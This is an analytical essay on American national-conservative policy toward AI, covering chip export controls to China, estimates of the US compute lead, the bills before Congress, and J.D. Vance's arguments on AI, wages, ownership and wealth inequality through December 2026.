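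The argument that selling chips abroad makes buyers dependent on American technology has some basis. Nvidia's customers write their programs with its proprietary software, CUDA, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that the country with the largest ecosystem of developers and users will win the AI race. But the institute wants to win customers in third countries and keep the chips out of China. A nationalist can therefore accept the argument about dependence and still support a ban on selling chips to China.

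American Compass calls the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips the "addiction thesis", and replies that American companies have tried this before. In its account, China acquires foreign technology, learns to make it, subsidises its own producers until they dominate, and then uses that dominance as a weapon. It expects China to use American chips only until its own are ready. The group adds that big American technology companies are already designing their own chips to avoid depending on Nvidia, and that the Chinese government, which has stronger motives, can be expected to do the same.

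Beijing's conduct since January mostly supports this reply. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves some chip imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, and conclude that the H200 policy does not appear to have changed its drive for self-sufficiency. A government that rations American chips can stop its companies from becoming dependent on them. But Beijing's reluctance to buy made the H200 decision less harmful than Cass had feared.

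The controls could still be speeding up Chinese chipmaking. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. His examples show that China doesn't need controls to prompt it to build an industry, but they don't show that controls have no effect. With Nvidia absent, Huawei has less competition for Chinese customers.

### How large is the American lead?

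In a *Washington Post* article, Cass offered the main evidence that export controls work. He wrote that since October 2022 the American share of AI computing power had risen from 51 to 74 per cent, while China's had fallen from 33 to 14 per cent. The latest figures amount to a fivefold American lead. American Compass uses almost identical shares, which come from a list of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025.

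That list includes only a minority of the world's AI computing capacity, and it sorts machines by location, so American chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share. Chips smuggled into China are also easy to miss. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip) into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

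Feith instead estimates new production for 2026. He puts American output at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, which makes the American lead at least fortyfold. This supports Cass's view that the lead is large, but it doesn't show whether his fivefold figure for installed compute still holds, because many American chips go to buyers in other countries and China also has chips that it bought or smuggled in earlier years.

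It is also unclear how much of the American lead is due to export controls. American companies spent enormous sums on data centres over the same period, which would have raised the American share even if China had been free to buy. The controls probably matter most for Chinese chip production, because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. These machines print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

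### The bills in Congress

Cass endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act in his testimony, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 42 to 2. The committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8 in April. In July, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got his version of AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). American Compass then joined Heritage Action, a conservative campaign group, in urging House leaders to keep all three measures. Their letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), cited reports that a Chinese company had trained its Kimi K3 model on banned Nvidia chips, at least partly inside China.

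On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three bills to the defence bill for 2027. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The measures would work as follows:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** bans sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and also covers remote access.
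- **Chip Security Act:** directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China, including those of ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and gives allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

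As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the package. It is weaker than American Compass asked for, because the Blackwell ban could expire and officials could still license H200 exports. In practice, Nvidia had already stopped selling H200s under licence, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

Enforcing export controls may matter as much as how they are written. At a hearing on the day of Scott's decision, Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott told him that "profit will never come before patriotism" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). American Compass notes that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the annual budget for enforcing export controls.

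### Is withholding a product industrial policy?

An export ban meant only to weaken the Chinese army, like a ban on selling missiles, does not meet Juhász and colleagues' definition of industrial policy, because it is not meant to reshape the American economy. It may even hurt the industry that the CHIPS Act supports by taking customers from American chip designers and toolmakers.

But Cass also wants to keep scarce chips for American buyers, and this part of his case is industrial policy. Limiting exports leaves more chips for American AI companies and cloud providers, and may lower the price they pay. This resembles a subsidy that Nvidia's shareholders pay for instead of taxpayers. The January rule caps Chinese sales at half of American sales for the same purpose. If chips become plentiful, this reason for a ban will disappear, but the military one will remain.

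Export controls share some of the political risks of subsidies. Officials have to decide which chips are too powerful to export, and a small change in the threshold can be worth billions of dollars to one company. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. Banks said the company had spent $5 million on the campaign.

Vance's position is less clear. Huang testified that Vance, the best-known national conservative in elected office, had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return from a brief absence, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Vance had made the offer by December, and Nvidia was the company Cass had criticised most. Cass had told Congress in January that elected representatives, not corporations, should set export policy.

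## AI: growth, workers and who gets the gains

Vance has done the most to extend the national conservatives' argument from factories to AI. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned that heavy regulation could kill a new industry, and promised that the administration would steer AI towards making workers more productive instead of replacing them. One journalist thought the speech exposed a conflict in Trump's coalition between populists and the tech right, the investors, founders and officials who want fast AI development with little regulation. Vance answered a month later at a conference hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said that workers and innovators had the same enemy, cheap labour (Vance, 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*).

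### Cheap labour as the common enemy

Vance blamed two mistakes for forty years of failed economic policy. First, leaders assumed that rich countries could keep designing products while poor countries made them. But designers and manufacturers share knowledge and sometimes staff, so the countries with the factories also became good at design. Second, leaders let companies become dependent on cheap labour, whether from workers abroad or immigrants at home, which left those companies little reason to buy better machines.

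Vance wants to use tariffs and border enforcement to take cheap labour away from companies. He argues that they would then have to invest in technology, their workers would produce more per hour, and wages would rise. He was even willing to welcome the ordering kiosks that McDonald's installs when wages go up.

He offered little evidence that cheap labour holds back productivity. He said productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported a lot of cheap labour, from Canada to Britain, but there could be other reasons for that. The more important weakness for AI is the last step of his argument, from higher productivity to higher wages, which holds only if employers still need the workers.

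Vance gave the example of the cash machine, which many people in the 1970s feared would replace bank tellers. By his account, more people now work in customer service in finance than when it was invented, and their work is better paid and more interesting. But customer service in finance is a much wider category than bank tellers, so the comparison doesn't show what happened to tellers. A cash machine also does only a small part of a teller's job, and a bank would have little reason to keep the teller if a system could do nearly all of it.

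AI that does jobs alone would itself be cheap labour. An employer who once sent work to Shenzhen could send it to a data centre in Virginia, and neither tariffs nor border controls would prevent this. Vance's reasoning therefore holds only for AI that helps people do their jobs. He said there was "too much fear" of replacement, but that is a forecast, and the rest of his argument depends on it.

Vance also rejected the common proposal to respond to automation by taxing the winners and supporting everyone else. He recalled a Silicon Valley dinner in about 2016 where he had worried that people who lost their jobs would lose their sense of purpose, even if they had enough money. The head of a multibillion-dollar company told him that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would replace that purpose. Vance told the story as a joke, but he was making the same point as Rubio about dignified work.

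### What the 2025 programme would do

Little of what Vance promised in March 2025 was industrial policy for AI. Tariffs to protect carmaking are industrial policy because they favour one sector, and so is an immediate tax deduction for building factories. But the same deduction for equipment and research is open to any industry. Vance said a country has to lead in energy production to lead in AI, but he proposed to make energy cheaper mainly by removing environmental rules, which is deregulation.

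AI companies also have a weaker claim to subsidies than most of the industries that Cass and Rubio wanted to help. They argued that investors neglect those industries, but investors have not neglected AI. The argument still applies to the chip factories that AI companies depend on. For the AI companies themselves, the harder problem is who gets the gains.

The deduction for equipment could make that problem slightly worse. Companies can already deduct wages in the year they pay them, and the new rule treats machines the same way, which makes machines cheaper relative to workers. This may raise productivity in a factory with old tools, as Vance wants, but it also makes servers cheaper for an insurer choosing between servers and clerks.

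### Bargaining power

American Compass shares Vance's belief that high wages and innovation can support each other, but does not expect this to happen by itself. The overview to its essay collection on technology and labour, *For Whom the Machine Toils* (2025), describes rapid technological progress as the formula for raising productivity and wages, but calls the arrangement "not guaranteed". It argues that workers also need the power to refuse low pay, so that companies have to earn their profits by investing in better equipment and workers can then claim a share of the extra output.

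One of the essays warns that parts of America once tried holding wages down to attract factories, and that this only prepared the way for companies to move the work abroad. The collection also criticises labour activists who see new technology as a threat, and it includes a conversation with the president of the Teamsters union about how unions can work with technology.

This argument is more complete than Vance's because it explains why workers would receive part of the gains. But workers have bargaining power because they can stop working, as when a strike at a car plant halts the assembly line. If AI could handle an insurer's claims, a strike by the claims department would cost the insurer much less, and a generous pay settlement would give it another reason to switch to AI. Expensive labour would still make the company invest, as American Compass expects, but it would invest in AI that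 replaces the workers.

Another essay in the collection recommends making workers owners. This would protect them better if AI replaces their work, because shareholders get paid whether or not the company needs their labour. How much they gain would depend largely on which companies they own shares in. If most of the profit from automating insurance goes to AI developers and chip designers, for example, a stake in the insurer may not be worth much.

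### From jobs to wealth

In June 2026 Vance told the podcast The Diary Of A CEO (2026) that he did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment and had seen no evidence of it in the data. He suspected that AI executives made dire predictions partly because frightening claims about a product make it sound effective. He had once believed that automation made the loss of American factory jobs inevitable, but he now thought this was false because factory jobs had kept growing in other countries.

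That is a fair criticism of people who blame machines for everything. But China has since been losing factory jobs too, while remaining the world's leading manufacturer, which suggests that machines also eliminate factory work.

Vance worried more about inequality. He said that after the Industrial Revolution more people had jobs than before, but the rich became much richer, and that this led to fascism and communism in Europe. He made the same point about AI to the podcaster Joe Rogan in July. *J.D. Vance, Ownership Advocate* (Hand, 2026) quotes him as saying that if the new wealth all goes to one group, "you're going to have communism."

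The historical evidence is weaker than Vance suggested. Communists first took power in Russia and later in China, when both countries were largely agricultural, while Sweden and Switzerland industrialised without a revolution of either kind. But his argument doesn't depend on a revolution. People who cannot buy a home while someone else owns 35 mansions, to use his example, may well vote for policies he would dislike.

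Vance took his answer from *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on relations between workers and employers. Vance described its message as a middle way, between socialism and small children working in factories, that gives workers a say in how the economy treats them. Hand connects this with distributism, a Catholic doctrine that favours widespread ownership. According to Shortform's summary of the Rogan interview, *#2526*, Vance also wanted to modernise unions and thought that young people who see no path to ownership turn to socialism. Al Majalla's *The intellectual odyssey of JD Vance* adds that he proposed to counter AI's "hyper-monopolist" tendencies.

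He had explained in June why he preferred this to redistribution. He doubted that a government could let AI companies accumulate trillions of dollars and then tax the money and hand it out, and he thought this would make the poor subservient to the rich. He wanted "predistribution" instead, which means giving people the power to bargain for a larger share in the first place. No single worker could negotiate with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, so workers would have to bargain together.

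The plan leaves a gap when a bookkeeper loses her job to an Anthropic model. Her union can bargain with her employer about when and how to use AI, but it has no contract with Anthropic, which collects the fees. Vance called unions "a very important model" but admitted that he had not worked out how any of this would operate in the age of AI. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) also found it unclear how his views would become policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

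### The dispute over speed

Vance has sided with the tech right on the pace of AI development. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow it down and described AI companies' own requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). But earlier that month he had expressed unease about some uses of AI and about treating it as a person, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). In June he had said he feared a social credit system in which an algorithm decides who may buy a beer.

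The tech right can make a good case for speed on the populists' own terms. If wages depend on productivity in the long run, as American Compass agrees, then delay costs workers money too. Rules that protect existing jobs help the people who hold them, but often at other workers' expense. For example, a union that keeps automated cranes out of a port raises costs for every factory that ships through it. Regulation can also protect the largest AI companies, which can afford lawyers that start-ups cannot. And China may press ahead with AI while the United States delays. In 2025 Vance pointed out that one Chinese state-owned firm had built more commercial ships in the previous year than the United States had since the Second World War. He doubted that a government with such ambitions would pass up the advantages of AI.

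Populists can accept most of this and still object, because the long-run benefits may come too late for a worker of 50. After the "China shock", the advice to "learn to code", which Vance mocked in his speech, did little for men who had lost factory work. If AI spreads faster than people can retrain or move, the same could happen to office workers in many more places at once. A slower pace would give them time. The American lead in compute, which national conservatives themselves emphasise, suggests that the country could slow down somewhat without falling behind, although nobody knows by how much.

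Both camps can therefore support fast growth in principle and still disagree about what to do when an employer wants to replace its staff with AI. Vance told them in 2025 that cheap foreign labour was their common enemy, but it plays no part in that employer's decision.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Trump has considered a more direct way to share the gains, through a public stake in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wanted the government to take a 50 per cent stake in the largest AI companies and sit on their boards. Vance said Trump liked the idea of a public stake as a kind of sovereign wealth fund, though perhaps not one that large.

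Such a fund would have a different purpose from the Intel stake, which came with terms meant to keep the company making chips. A fund that only collected dividends from AI companies would share out their profits without changing what the economy produces, so it would hardly be industrial policy by the definition Juhász and colleagues use.

*AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) sets out the Cato Institute's objections to government ownership of shares in AI companies. Washington already regulates these companies, buys from them and controls their exports. If it also owned shares in some, their competitors could not tell whether a contract or licence reflected merit or the government's wish to protect its investment, and start-ups would need lobbyists as much as engineers. When the Treasury held shares in General Motors and Chrysler after the 2008 crisis,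 both companies faced political lobbying over which dealerships and plants to close. Those stakes were at least meant to be temporary. Huddleston and DeHaven also compare choosing AI's permanent winners today to choosing, in 1996, the internet giants of 2026.

A fund that held small, non-voting stakes in many companies would not have to pick winners, but it would still give the government a financial interest in rules it should decide on other grounds. For example, the fund would lose money if officials delayed the release of a dangerous model.

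Another of the article's examples supports its case less well. In June 2026 the administration suddenly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company suspended access to them for all users. The government owned no part of Anthropic and didn't need a stake to impose the controls. As a shareholder, it might have been more reluctant to act. That would have benefited Anthropic's customers but, if the controls were justified, harmed everyone else.

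Huddleston and DeHaven mention wider private ownership as an alternative, which is close to what Vance says he wants. They do not explain how people without savings would acquire shares.

### The Samford speech

Vance made his most detailed proposals on wealth on 1 December 2026, a month after Republicans lost both houses of Congress. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *JD Vance Embraces Economic Populism* (2026), called the week's remarks his first step towards a platform for the 2028 presidential election. Speaking at Samford University, a Christian university in Alabama, he said that Republicans could no longer ignore wealth inequality. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a digest of news reports, lists his main proposals:

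- a cap on credit card interest rates
- a tax credit for people who care for family members
- federal health subsidies paid straight to individuals
- an expansion of Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children created by the 2025 tax law

Of these, only the children's accounts would spread ownership. A child whose account holds a broad fund of American shares owns a tiny part of the listed American companies that profit from AI. But the money can't be withdrawn until adulthood, so it would not help a parent who loses a job next year. The caregiver credit is closer to the redistribution that Vance criticised in June than to giving workers bargaining power.

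The reported proposals include nothing on unions or on the profits of AI companies. Vance did discuss AI, but as a free speech issue, complaining that the people who build the most powerful models are mostly secular and progressive. He asked Congress to protect free speech in an age of superintelligence. In July he had called the distribution of AI wealth the fundamental challenge, but five months later he still had no specific policy for it.

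Free-market conservatives objected to the premise. In *JD Vance Adopts Democratic Rhetoric on Wealth Inequality*, Rothman (2026) cited research finding that the richest Americans' share of wealth has changed little in three decades, once economists count Social Security, the public pension. He also argued that large fortunes often come from products that benefit everyone, such as WhatsApp, which made its founders billions of dollars and gave 1.5 billion people free phone calls.

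The same could be true of AI. A family that could never afford a tutor or a lawyer might get much of the same help for almost nothing, and would be better off however rich the developers became. But AI, unlike WhatsApp, may compete for its users' jobs, and evidence from the past three decades can't settle what effect it will have over the next three. Vance's claim is also partly about status, since he thinks people hate being poor relative to others even when they have iPhones.

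McGillis (2026), another free-market critic, argued in *JD Vance's Economic Populism Is Out of Step with American Workers* that even blue-collar workers had turned against Trump's tariffs, and that Vance would take the party further towards state capitalism just as voters were recoiling from its costs. Vance drew the opposite lesson. Mitchell (2026) reported in *The Future of the Republican Party, According to Vance* that he told the Samford audience that voters had rebelled against politicians who broke their promises.

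The election is weak evidence for either view. Inflation was above 3.5 per cent and petrol prices were close to a ten-year high. The day after the vote, Vance himself had blamed the defeat on the war with Iran. Voters could have punished the governing party for any of these reasons without having an opinion on who should own AI companies.
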